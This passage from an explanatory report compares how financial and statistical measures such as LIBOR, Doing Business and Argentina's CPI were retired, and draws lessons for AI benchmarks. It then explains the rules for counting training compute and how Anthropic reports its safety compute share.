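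These estimates come from a model and depend heavily on where the borrowed money goes. For each dollar companies drew in the 2020 pandemic, they left an average of 94 cents on deposit with the same group of banks, which protected most banks from the extra cost. If banks expected that to happen again, the switch could even increase lending.

Bailey thought that many users had never needed the bank-risk charge. A household with a mortgage gains nothing from paying more when banks look weak, and many traders only wanted to bet on the general level of interest rates. They used LIBOR because everyone else did. *Beyond LIBOR* (2019), from the Bank for International Settlements, suggested that several rates might therefore coexist, each for a different purpose. Users of a popular AI benchmark can also have different needs. Buyers used SWE-bench Verified to choose a coding tool, while OpenAI used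 it in safety assessments. The best successor for one purpose may be a poor one for the other.

### The fixed spread

Because SOFR leaves out bank risk, it is usually lower than LIBOR. If a lender simply replaced LIBOR with SOFR, the borrower would get an unearned discount. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for derivatives, therefore consulted its industry on a correction. ISDA's *IBOR Fallback Rate Adjustments Rule Book* (2025) sets the correction at the median difference between the two rates over five years. A median is a sensible choice because a few weeks of panic hardly affect it.

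Paul, Weiss' *LIBOR Cessation* explains that the FCA's announcement on 5 March 2021 fixed the period for the calculation as the five years before that day. For three-month dollar LIBOR, the result was 0.26161 percentage points. Congress later wrote the same figure into law in the U.S. Code's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR)*.

The table shows one quarter's interest on a $1 million loan, assuming SOFR compounds to 5% a year, the contract adds a 2% margin, and the quarter is 90 days of a 360-day year.

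| | Annual rate | Interest for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| SOFR plus margin | 7.00000% | $17,500 |
| SOFR plus spread plus margin | 7.26161% | $18,154 |

The spread is worth $654 a quarter, or about $2,616 a year. On $1 trillion of such loans, leaving it out would move $2.6 billion a year from lenders to borrowers.

A fixed spread can match the old rate only on average. If a crisis pushed three-month LIBOR 1.5 points above SOFR, the borrower in the example would pay $15,000 a year above SOFR on the old contract, but still $2,616 on the converted one. The gap on the day of the switch could also differ from the five-year median, so Congress phased in the fixed spread for consumers over a year. Their adjustment starts at the actual gap on the last day of LIBOR and moves in a straight line to the fixed spread. If the last gap were 0.10 points, the adjustment after six months would be about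 0.18 points.

Most AI benchmarks could not use a constant like this. The gap between LIBOR and SOFR on any given day was the same for every borrower, but the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differs from model to model, so adding one number to every score would favour some developers over others. The spread also only had to keep payments roughly fair. A lender and a borrower can settle for $654, but a forecaster can't determine by agreement how an old model would have done on a new test.

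### What the old contracts said

A fallback is a rule agreed in advance for what replaces a measure that no longer exists. Most LIBOR contracts had one, but these fallbacks were meant for events like a computer failure or a bank holiday. According to ARRC, they could handle a few missing days but would have caused serious problems if LIBOR had ended permanently.

| Contract | What the typical clause required |
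|---|---|
| Derivatives | Ask several banks for quotes; no rule if fewer than two reply |
| Business loans | Ask for quotes, then switch to a base rate well above LIBOR |
| Floating-rate notes | Ask for quotes, then keep the last LIBOR value for good |
| Adjustable-rate mortgages | Let the holder of the loan choose a new rate; usually no rule for adjusting the margin |

Few banks would have given quotes, so the same event would have affected each kind of contract differently. A company that had used a derivative to hedge a floating-rate loan against rate rises might have owed a much higher rate on the loan while the derivative had no defined payment. Floating-rate notes would have become fixed-rate bonds. Changing the terms of a note or a loan from several lenders often required the consent of every holder, which made it difficult or impossible to fix these contracts.

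For derivatives, ISDA wrote a standard amendment in 2020 that firms could sign once to change all their contracts with other signatories. The amendment replaced LIBOR with SOFR plus the fixed spread and defined the trigger precisely, so there was no argument about when it applied. On the day of the FCA's announcement, ISDA (2021) confirmed that it counted as an "index cessation event" for all 35 rates.

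ARRC wrote similar clauses for loans, notes and mortgages. At first it also offered a version for business loans under which the parties would negotiate a replacement rate when one was needed. In 2020 it withdrew that version and recommended only clauses that name the replacement in advance, because negotiated replacements would have required thousands of borrowers and lenders to negotiate at the same time.

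Many older contracts could not adopt any of this, and Congress dealt with them in the LIBOR Act of March 2022. The Act works in steps:

1. It cancels any clause that tells someone to ask banks for quotes, or that relies on an old LIBOR value.
2. If what remains names a clear replacement, such as the prime rate, that replacement applies.
3. If the contract instead gives someone the power to choose, that person may choose the SOFR-based rate selected by the Federal Reserve, with protection from lawsuits. If the person makes no choice in time, that rate applies anyway.
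4. If the contract has neither, the Federal Reserve's rate applies automatically.

The second step left some borrowers with a fallback clause worse off than those without one. A business loan that fell back to the prime rate kept that clause, however expensive, because Congress chose to respect what the parties had written.

American law does not govern contracts written under English law, so the FCA also ordered a temporary substitute. The FCA's *US dollar LIBOR panel has now ceased* (2023) explains that from July 2023 the administrator calculated one-, three- and six-month "synthetic" LIBOR from a forward-looking version of SOFR plus the fixed spread. The FCA banned its use in new contracts, declared it permanently unrepresentative of the market that LIBOR had measured, and ended it after 15 months. Anyone who publishes converted scores under an old AI benchmark's name should likewise label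 them unrepresentative of what the benchmark measured, because readers will otherwise mistake estimates for measurements.

The transition from LIBOR avoided serious disruption, but ARRC estimates that it took billions of dollars and millions of hours of work. It also relied on powers that hardly anyone has over an AI benchmark. The FCA could compel banks to keep contributing to LIBOR for a time, and Congress could rewrite private contracts. ARC Prize and Epoch AI have neither power, so a buyer who puts a benchmark score into a contract needs to include a good fallback clause from the start.

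### Doing Business: a ranking that stopped without notice

The World Bank published its Doing Business reports from 2003 to 2019. They compared the rules local companies faced when they started up, borrowed, paid taxes or went bankrupt, and the last edition ranked 190 economies. Governments used their rank as a target. In 2012 Russia's president ordered that the country rise from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and India's government aimed for the top 50.

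In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in the data for two editions of *Doing Business*, and the World Bank paused the next one (World Bank, 2021). An internal audit led to corrections. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that China should have been 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th, and that Saudi Arabia lost its place as the most improved economy in the 2020 edition. Outside investigators then concluded that insiders had pressured the researchers to change their findings (Conversable Economist, *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report*, 2021). They alleged changes to China's indicators for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes (niepelt.ch, *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*). A senior official they named rejected their account.

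The World Bank ended its Doing Business report on 16 September 2021, the day after the date on the investigators' findings. Eight days earlier, its evaluation office had sent management a draft study of how countries used the report's indicators. After the cancellation, the evaluators had to turn their recommendations into general lessons, according to World Bank IEG's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

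Russia's deadline had already passed when the ranking ended, with the country in 31st place. India was 63rd in the last edition, and without new editions its government could neither reach the top 50 nor be shown to have failed. India continued its reforms but now tracked them with its own figures. Mint's *Ease of doing business* (2026), an opinion article, lists seven rounds of a national action plan, more than 9,700 reforms by Indian states and over 47,000 compliance requirements removed. These figures count what governments did, while the old rank was at least an outsider's view of the result. An AI developer that moves from a public benchmark to an internal one makes a similar change.

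The World Bank keeps its audits of Doing Business online, along with a spreadsheet of corrected figures up to the 2020 edition, but the time series can't be continued. The report's successor, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in 2024 with 50 economies and covered 101 in 2025. The World Bank's *More about us* explains that B-READY surveys companies as well as experts, covers different topics and has no overall score. No edition of the old report overlaps with the new one, so nobody can link the two as US officials linked their death statistics, by coding the same deaths twice. B-READY is also still changing. Its questions on business registration describe a typical foreign firm, whose capital was set at ten times national income per head in 2025 and at $500,000 in every economy in 2026.

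The Bank deliberately dropped the overall score and instead sorts economies into fifths on each of three broad measures and ten topics, but people still made a ranking. In January 2026 a Philippine official welcomed the country's position as 53rd of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). Someone must have calculated that rank by averaging the separate scores. It hides what the Bank wanted readers to see, since an article in the Inquirer puts the country in the top quarter for its regulations but the bottom fifth for how efficiently they work in practice. The maintainer of an AI index who replaces a total with separate scores should expect people to average them, and could at least publish a warning about what an average would hide.

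There is a case for the World Bank's decision to end its Doing Business ranking without notice. In 2017 nobody was accusing the banks of falsifying LIBOR, so its users could safely rely on it for a few more years. But once people have altered a measure, each new edition misleads more users. The World Bank could still have stopped the ranking at once and kept collecting a few of the old indicators, without publishing ranks, until the new method was ready. Researchers would then have had a period covered by both old and new data.

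AI evaluators, like the World Bank, face pressure from those they rank. The governments that Doing Business ranked also own the World Bank, and AI developers fund some of the tests that rank their models, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. However, evaluators can create an overlap between an old test and a new one after the change by running old models on the new test, if those models are still available. Business surveys lack this advantage because researchers can't give a new questionnaire to companies as they were in 2015.

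### Argentina: a measure that kept its name

Argentina kept publishing its consumer price index for years after many people stopped believing it. In early 2007 the government replaced the staff in charge of the index at the national statistics office, and official inflation soon fell well below what shoppers and private economists observed. The office published the index under the same name until February 2014, when it switched to a new national index, which it published until late 2015.

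The economist Alberto Cavallo tested the official figures in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013). From October 2007 to March 2011, his software collected daily prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. An index from one supermarket leaves out rent and most services, but in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela it came close to official inflation. In Argentina it showed prices rising by about 20% a year, against an official rate of about 8%.

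The result is convincing because the online index did not fail in the four other countries, as it should have if supermarket websites gave a misleading picture of inflation in general. Compounded over three and a half years, the two Argentine rates imply that prices rose by about 89% on the online index and about 31% on the official one. The government had issued bonds whose value rose with the official index. If the online figure was right, bondholders received about 30% less than they would have with full protection from inflation.

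Different users chose different substitutes:

- *The Economist* dropped the official figure in 2012 and printed one from PriceStats, a company that grew out of Cavallo's research.
- Opposition members of Congress published an average of private forecasters' estimates, after the government fined some of those firms for publishing their own.
- Many researchers used the indices of provinces whose statistics offices had stayed independent, such as San Luis.
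- The inflation-linked bonds stayed with the official index, because their terms named it.

Of the groups listed, only bondholders could not switch, and they bore the cost. After a change of government in December 2015, the statistics office suspended the national index. It referred users to the figures for San Luis and the city of Buenos Aires until a new index was ready in mid-2016, and warned them to treat the 2007–2015 data with reservations. The International Monetary Fund, which had censured Argentina over its data in 2013, lifted the censure in November 2016.

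Cavallo's method works for AI as well. An evaluator who doubts one developer's published scores can rerun the test on models from several developers. If the results match the published scores for four companies but fall far short for the fifth, the evaluator's setup probably isn't the reason, although a harness that suits some models better than others could produce the same pattern. The comparison requires access to the tasks, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun its internal tests the way anyone can look up a supermarket price. A false score on a public test should be easier to challenge than Argentina's inflation rate was, because an AI company can't fine its critics for publishing a different number.

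### October 2025: a month that nobody measured

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not send staff to collect prices. It did not try to collect October's prices afterwards, because shops can't reliably reconstruct what they charged a month earlier. The official consumer price index therefore goes from September to November, with no overall figure for October.

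The BLS still needed earlier prices to compare with November's, and for many items it carried an older price forward. The effect on rents lasted longest. The BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six groups and visits one group a month, so it checks each home's rent twice a year. It converts that group's six-month change into a monthly rate. Because it had no data from the October group, it in effect recorded no rise in rents for that month.

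Rents, including the estimated rent of owner-occupied homes, make up about a third of the index. If rents were rising by 0.25% a month, the missing rise lowered the whole index by about 0.08%, which is a large part of a typical monthly increase of 0.2% or 0.3%. The error lasted until the BLS returned to the same homes in April 2026. It then compared their rents with those of a year earlier but still treated the change as six months' worth, so the April index included about two months of rent increases, which brought it back to the right level.

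The error lasts longer in twelve-month comparisons, which were slightly too low from November 2025 to March 2026 and will be slightly too high from November 2026 to March 2027, because the later comparisons start from an index that was too low. October 2026 will have no figure from a year earlier to compare with. The BLS also resumed collection only in mid-November 2025, when shops were already offering holiday discounts, which probably lowered that month's figure a little further.

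Owners of inflation-linked Treasury bonds needed a number for October, and unlike Argentina's bondholders they had a good fallback. The US Treasury's rules tell it to assume that prices rose at the average monthly rate of the previous year. The index was 324.800 in September 2025 and 315.301 a year earlier, so the calculation is

324.800 × (324.800 / 315.301)^(1/12) = 325.604

The Treasury used that figure, and under its rules, payments based on it stand even if an official one is published later. November's published index was 324.122, lower than the substitute for October. Nobody had to argue about using the substitute, because the formula was in the bonds' terms when investors bought them.

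The statisticians were right to leave the missing figure blank, because a historical record should show that nobody took the measurement. The Treasury was also right to fill it in, because payments have to be calculated from some number by a certain day. A company that promises a customer quarterly benchmark results could likewise set a rule for what counts if a test doesn't run, and still leave that quarter blank on its chart.

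The Treasury's formula itself would work poorly for AI, because prices seldom change much in a month but capabilities can. On the UK's simulated network attack, OpenAI's models went from no successes to a perfect record between the July and November 2026 releases. Anyone who had carried July's result forward would have missed the change. Missed measurements are also hard to recover, because outsiders cannot test a model after its developer shuts it down unless they have downloaded its weights.

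### Steps for an orderly withdrawal

A maintainer can adapt these cases to an AI benchmark or index as follows.

1. **Decide whether the measure is safe to use while it winds down.** A saturated test gives little information but does no harm for a few more months. If someone has altered the results, or the answers have leaked, the maintainer should suspend new results immediately.
2. **Find out who depends on it, and for what.** A leaderboard's maintainer can ask users to register any contract, safety policy or forecast that names the test. Bank regulators made such an inventory for LIBOR in 2014 and found uses well beyond finance.
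3. **Check the successor independently, then run both.** The overlap should include weak and old models as well as the leaders, and the maintainer should schedule it before developers retire the old models.
4. **Announce a date, and say exactly what is ending.** The notice should give the version, harness and task set, since a contract may refer to only one of them. One public statement should count as the trigger for every fallback.
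5. **Close the test to new uses first.** People with existing commitments can then finish them on the old terms.
6. **Label any bridge and give it an end date.** Converted scores need a different name or a visible mark, and the maintainer should publish the method.
7. **Keep the record.** That means the scores, corrections, code and reasons for the decision, and the tasks too unless secrecy still protects another test. Gaps should stay visible.

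The length of notice is the hardest part to copy for AI benchmarks. LIBOR's users had almost six years' notice, while the second version of FrontierMath was saturated about three months after its release. A test can stop being useful before any reasonable notice period ends, so AI users need a fallback even more than banks did. Those who write a score into law can also change its definition, as US officials did with the measure of computer performance in their export rules.

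A workable clause in a private contract might require a supplier's model to score at least 70% on a stated version of a coding test, run by a named evaluator in its standard harness. If the evaluator announces the end of that version, the parties move to the successor it names. The contract lists five models that scored close to 70% on the old test, and their average score on the new test becomes the pass mark. Using five models from several developers limits the effect of any one model that happens to suit the new test. If the evaluator names no successor within 60 days, a second evaluator, also named in the contract, chooses one. Results from before the announcement remain valid.

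The successor needs a fallback too. ARRC made sure that SOFR derivatives had a list of replacements to try in order: a rate recommended by the Federal Reserve, then a second overnight rate, then the Federal Reserve's own target. SOFR's replacements were easy to find because several overnight rates move closely together. AI tests often rank the same models differently, so before signing, the parties should check how their second and third choices would have ranked a few known models.

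## Counting training compute under different rules

Two careful analysts can publish training compute figures for the same model that differ by a factor of two. One of them may have guessed an input wrongly, or both may have calculated correctly but counted different things, because training now involves several kinds of computation and analysts disagree about which belong in the total. When a developer or a database changes what it includes, its new figures aren't directly comparable with its old ones, even though both are in FLOP.

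### Estimating compute from the model

The usual formula for training compute counts six FLOP per parameter per token. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes another four FLOP per parameter.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

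The parameter count should cover only the parameters that are active for each token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so counting all their parameters would make the compute figure far too high. The token count should include repeats. In its July guidelines for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model trained 164 times over on 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion in all. Leaving out the repeats would make the compute figure 164 times too low.

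The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the comparisons a model makes between tokens, which grows as texts get longer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula against a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. A developer that knows its own inputs can therefore expect an error of a few per cent on an ordinary model. Outsiders often have to guess the inputs, and guessing one at twice its true value doubles the result.

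### Estimating compute from the hardware

The other method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives 30% to 50% for large training runs.

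Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 2,592,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The compute estimate would be 0.78 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation and 1.30 × 10²⁵ at 50%. An outsider who knew everything about the run except its utilisation would still be uncertain by about a quarter in either direction.

The peak speed can introduce a larger error. Some chips can skip part of the work if half the numbers in every small block are zero, a pattern called fine-grained sparsity. Manufacturers may quote a peak that assumes this pattern and is twice the ordinary, or dense, peak. For a run that did not use sparsity, putting the sparse peak into the formula with the same 40% utilisation gives 2.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If utilisation is also measured against the sparse peak, it becomes 20% and the result is the same as with the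 dense peak.

Number precision can cause a similar error. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the analyst has to use the chip's peak speed for the format used in training. Many runs mix formats. If a chip uses several formats and the analyst can't separate the work done in each, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed for the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

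Reinforcement learning makes a single utilisation figure unreliable. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the time and uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on one kind of chip and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, although their appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning.

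Lower utilisation during reinforcement learning can cause large errors in compute estimates based on chip time. If the model above, with 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining at 40% utilisation, also had 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning at 10%, pretraining would take 26 days on 10,000 of the same chips and reinforcement learning would take 17. Reinforcement learning would account for 14% of the operations but 40% of the time. An outsider who knew that the chips ran for 43 days and assumed 40% utilisation throughout would estimate 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 43% too much.

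### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough detail. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. That gap seems to exceed the margin for error in the Commission's guidelines, which let developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A developer that reported 1.0 when the right figure was 1.4 would be outside that margin.

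One cause of disagreement is recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward calculation would add two FLOP per parameter per token, so the chips would perform eight instead of six. An estimate based on hardware use includes this extra third if its utilisation figure covers everything the chips did. The Commission excludes recomputation, and so does the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, because recomputation doesn't make the model more capable.

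Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and regulators to use an average. Their main text recommends a geometric mean and their annex a harmonic mean. For estimates of 1.0 and 1.4, these are 1.18 and 1.17, so the choice makes little difference. But neither average shows which estimate was wrong. The better reason to ask for both is that regulators can use a wide gap between them to look for a mistake or an activity the developer left out.

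If a regulator could have only one estimate, Erben and colleagues would choose the hardware one, because it reveals less about a model's design and a cloud company could confirm parts of it. Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it has the details, because as an outsider it usually has to guess utilisation. A developer can measure its own utilisation, so both preferences are reasonable.

### What belongs in the total

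The table compares what the four rule-makers include. A dash means that they give no specific rule.

| Activity or choice | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | leave out | leave out | leave out | count the final version only |
| Fine-tuning | count | – | count | separate column |
| Reinforcement learning | count | – | count, with the model's attempts | count |
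| Generating synthetic data | count if private | – | leave out if reusable | leave out |
| Training a teacher model | leave out | – | leave out | leave out |
| Number precision | all operations equal | all operations equal | all operations equal | all operations equal |
| Peak speed | dense in the examples | the chip's peak | peak for the format used | peak for the format used |

Synthetic data is training text generated by another model or by an earlier version of the model being trained. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model.

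The Commission's general rule specifies only "peak theoretical performance", which doesn't rule out the sparse figure, but its examples indicate that it means the dense one. They use 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. Denain and Wu list that number as the dense speed of the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak. A revised text could make this explicit by adding the word "dense".

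The earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model shows how much the counts differ between rules. Pretraining took 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, reinforcement learning took 1.5 × 10²⁴, and generating synthetic data took 1.0 × 10²⁴.

| Counting rule | Total, in 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.0 |
| Epoch AI, or Erben and colleagues | 10.5 |
| European Commission, if the synthetic data is public | 10.5 |
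| European Commission, if the synthetic data is private | 11.5 |

The model and its training are identical in every row, but the largest total is 28% above the smallest. In this example, the difference is enough to move the model across 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for extra duties.

Under the Commission's rules, a developer that publishes its synthetic data can leave out the compute used to generate it, so publication alone would lower this model's total from 11.5 to 10.5. The Commission reasons that public synthetic text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate any reusable synthetic data, partly because a developer that buys such data would otherwise get a lower count than one that makes its own. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among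 the activities to count.

Rejected samples can matter more than the choice between public and private. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted. Suppose the 1.0 × 10²⁴ in the example covered only the one in ten samples that the developer kept. Generating all the samples would then take 10 × 10²⁴, and the total would rise to 20.5 × 10²⁴.

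The compute counted for reinforcement learning depends on whether the rule includes the model's attempts or only the parameter updates that follow. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. They include the search because the games were useful only for training that program. The Commission uses two definitions. To decide whether a model poses a systemic risk, developers count all the compute that contributed to its abilities. For other models, training compute means only what "directly" contributes to parameter updates, so one model could have two correct figures under the same guidelines.

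The rules differ most for combined models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture of experts. The Commission would add up their compute and get 10²⁶. The Frontier Model Forum would too, provided the developer then trained them together. Erben and colleagues would use the largest single figure, 10²⁵, because they doubt that joining models adds much ability. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule by attaching many slightly smaller models to one large one.

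Precision is the choice everyone agrees on, but new methods could change that. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design that stores parameters as single bits, and suggest that its training might count as 0.16 FLOP per parameter per token instead of six, based on the energy it saves. Yet they also recommend counting every operation equally at any precision, and an operation that uses less energy would still count as one under that rule. Applying the energy correction would cut this model's pretraining figure from 9.0 × 10²⁴ to 0.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

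Rules about small omissions can also determine the result. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless a regulator asks about them. In the example, reinforcement learning is 14% of their total, so a developer could apparently leave it out and report 9.0 instead of 10.5 under their rule, but not under the Forum's.

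### The cost of everything that came before

All four leave out failed experiments, the largest omission in the table. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on the final training of released models with their total spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Final training accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, it accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly a year to the middle or autumn of 2025.

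A rule that attributed all R&D spending to the released models would therefore raise their total by a factor of about 4 to 10. The increase in FLOP would probably be smaller, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. The shares are also uncertain. Video models account for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and without them its share falls to about 12%.

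Leaving experiments out makes sense if the figure is meant to indicate what one model can do. An experiment may inform several later models, and nobody has a fair way to divide its compute among them. But the resulting figure is a poor guide to how much compute a company needs to reach the frontier, so it shouldn't be treated as the total compute used to develop a model.

### Why the pretraining count became less informative

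Pretraining once made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, so analysts could leave out the rest with little effect on their estimates. That changed when developers began to use much more compute for reinforcement learning, where each operation could improve a model more than an extra operation of pretraining.

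DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps of it. Those steps used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A count of pretraining compute alone would therefore be the same for both versions, and a count of all training compute would be only about 20% higher for the later one. This kind of training works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, as it can here, so the model's abilities in other areas may have improved less.

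Epoch AI also compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that Epoch thinks OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1 scored 77%. This is weaker evidence about training because o1 also generates more reasoning before it answers, and no count of training compute includes that.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training that started at a tenth of pretraining compute would match it within five months, and could then grow only about as fast as developers' total computing budgets. Even a short period of such growth is enough to make one year's pretraining count a poor guide to total training compute the next year.

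Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, so compute that shaped the student may be counted in the teacher's total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A regulator who saw only DistilBERT's compute figure would expect a much weaker model.

Leaving out the teacher's training avoids counting the same run again for every student. But the teacher also has to process the student's training text, which can take more compute than training the student. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model learned from a teacher with a trillion active parameters, which processed all 15 trillion tokens. At two FLOP per parameter per token, the teacher's work would be 30 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the student's own 9.0 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues would count that work. The Commission explicitly excludes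 only the teacher's training, and its general rule of counting whatever contributes to a model's abilities seems to include the teacher's processing of the text. A sentence in the guidelines would remove the doubt. For this model, whether to count that processing affects the total more than any other choice in the table except whether to count failed experiments.

### How a new rule changes a trend

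Suppose a developer's previous model took 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and another 0.1 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A year later, the developer trains the model in the example.

| Method | Earlier model | Later model | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining in both years | 2.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 times |
| Everything in both years | 2.1 | 11.5 | 5.5 times |
| Pretraining first, everything later | 2.0 | 11.5 | 5.75 times |

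The first two rows are both valid, and they differ because the newer activities grew faster than pretraining. The last row mixes two rules and overstates growth under either. The same mistake distorts the average less over a longer series. If pretraining had grown 4.5 times a year for four years and the analyst switched rules only for the final model, the calculated average would be about 4.8 times a year.

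Many published trends rely on Epoch AI's database, which listed about 21,000 models in March 2026, according to DataHub. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows several changes to the database's documentation. In June 2024, Epoch AI revised the sections on estimating compute and redefined its confidence labels as 90% intervals. It clarified which models count as frontier models in May 2025, and in July 2025 it extended the documentation from notable models to all models in the database. The entries don't list which models' figures changed, if any did, so checking whether a revision altered a trend requires a dated copy of the earlier data.

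The choice of models can alter a trend even if each model's compute figure stays the same. Suppose the geometric mean for a list of large models rises from 10²⁴ FLOP one year to 4.5 × 10²⁴ the next. Adding an equal number of small models at 10²² FLOP to the second year's list would lower that year's mean to about 2.1 × 10²³, and the chart would show a fall of almost 80% instead of a 4.5-fold rise. Analysts can avoid this by following only the largest models or by applying one selection rule to every year.

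Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from 2024, has a field for compute used in fine-tuning, while DataHub's 2026 copy has one for all post-training, which includes fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. Epoch AI's documentation puts fine-tuning in its own column, but its 2025 article describes the training-compute figure as the sum of pretraining and post-training, so a user who adds the columns could count the same work twice. In the example, adding 1.5 to a total that already includes it would give 12.0 instead of 10.5. Users can check the notes attached to each model to see what its total includes.

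Most of the estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's most reliable label, "Confident", means accurate to within a factor of three, and the others mean within a factor of 10 and about 30. If two "Confident" estimates a year apart were off by a factor of three in opposite directions, an apparent rise of 4.5 times could really be a halving or a 40-fold increase. Errors that large in both would be rare, and independent errors largely cancel out over hundreds of models, but a mistake that affects all recent models, such as leaving out reinforcement learning, does not.

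For some developers that don't disclose training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose scores and compute are both public, then finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's scores. Any problem with the benchmarks therefore affects the estimates. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, for example, all the models it compared scored higher, so applying a curve fitted to old scores to a new score would have overstated compute. The method also overestimates compute for models that use it more efficiently than their peers, and Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates for its Claude models had typically been too high. Epoch AI advises excluding these estimates from any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the result would be circular. They are easy to remove because the database records the estimation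 method.

Epoch AI has published an example of a new measure changing a trend, though for the world's stock of AI chips rather than for training. Its *Our latest work* page reports that capacity grew 2.6 times in one year when measured in 8-bit operations per second, but 4.6 times when measured by the ability to run AI agents, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI gave both results in one headline, so readers could see that the difference came from the measure.

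### Two figures for safety research at Anthropic

A share of compute depends on two counting rules, one for each half of the fraction. In September 2026 Anthropic published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that AI companies report how they divide their compute. Its own figures cover the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI R&D, and about 12% of the compute for R&D that AI itself drives, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

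The 12% and 6% figures describe different pools of compute, so the 12% does not mean that Anthropic did twice as much safety work as the 6% suggests. If the AI-driven work is part of the larger pool, it used at most about half of that pool's compute. Otherwise, the safety portion of the AI-driven work would alone exceed 6% of the whole. A rival with the same allocation could look twice as committed to safety as Anthropic does at 6% if it published only the safety share of its AI-driven work.

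The numerator, compute used for safety work, is just as open to interpretation. Infobae lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and evaluation as safety work. Another company might add tests it has to run before any release, or leave out research that also makes its models more useful. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers its estimates conservative and acknowledges the lack of standard methods. Some safety research depends more on people than on chips, so a low share of compute does not necessarily mean little effort.

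One week is also a short sample. If a company starts a large training run and counts it as R&D, its safety share falls that week even if its safety teams use as many chips as before. If companies published the weekly chip-hours in both the numerator and denominator, readers could see this and recalculate the share for several companies under one definition. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company. They could confirm the chip-hours, but companies would still have to agree on what counts as safety work before anyone could compare their shares.

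## Laws and company policies tied to a compute figure

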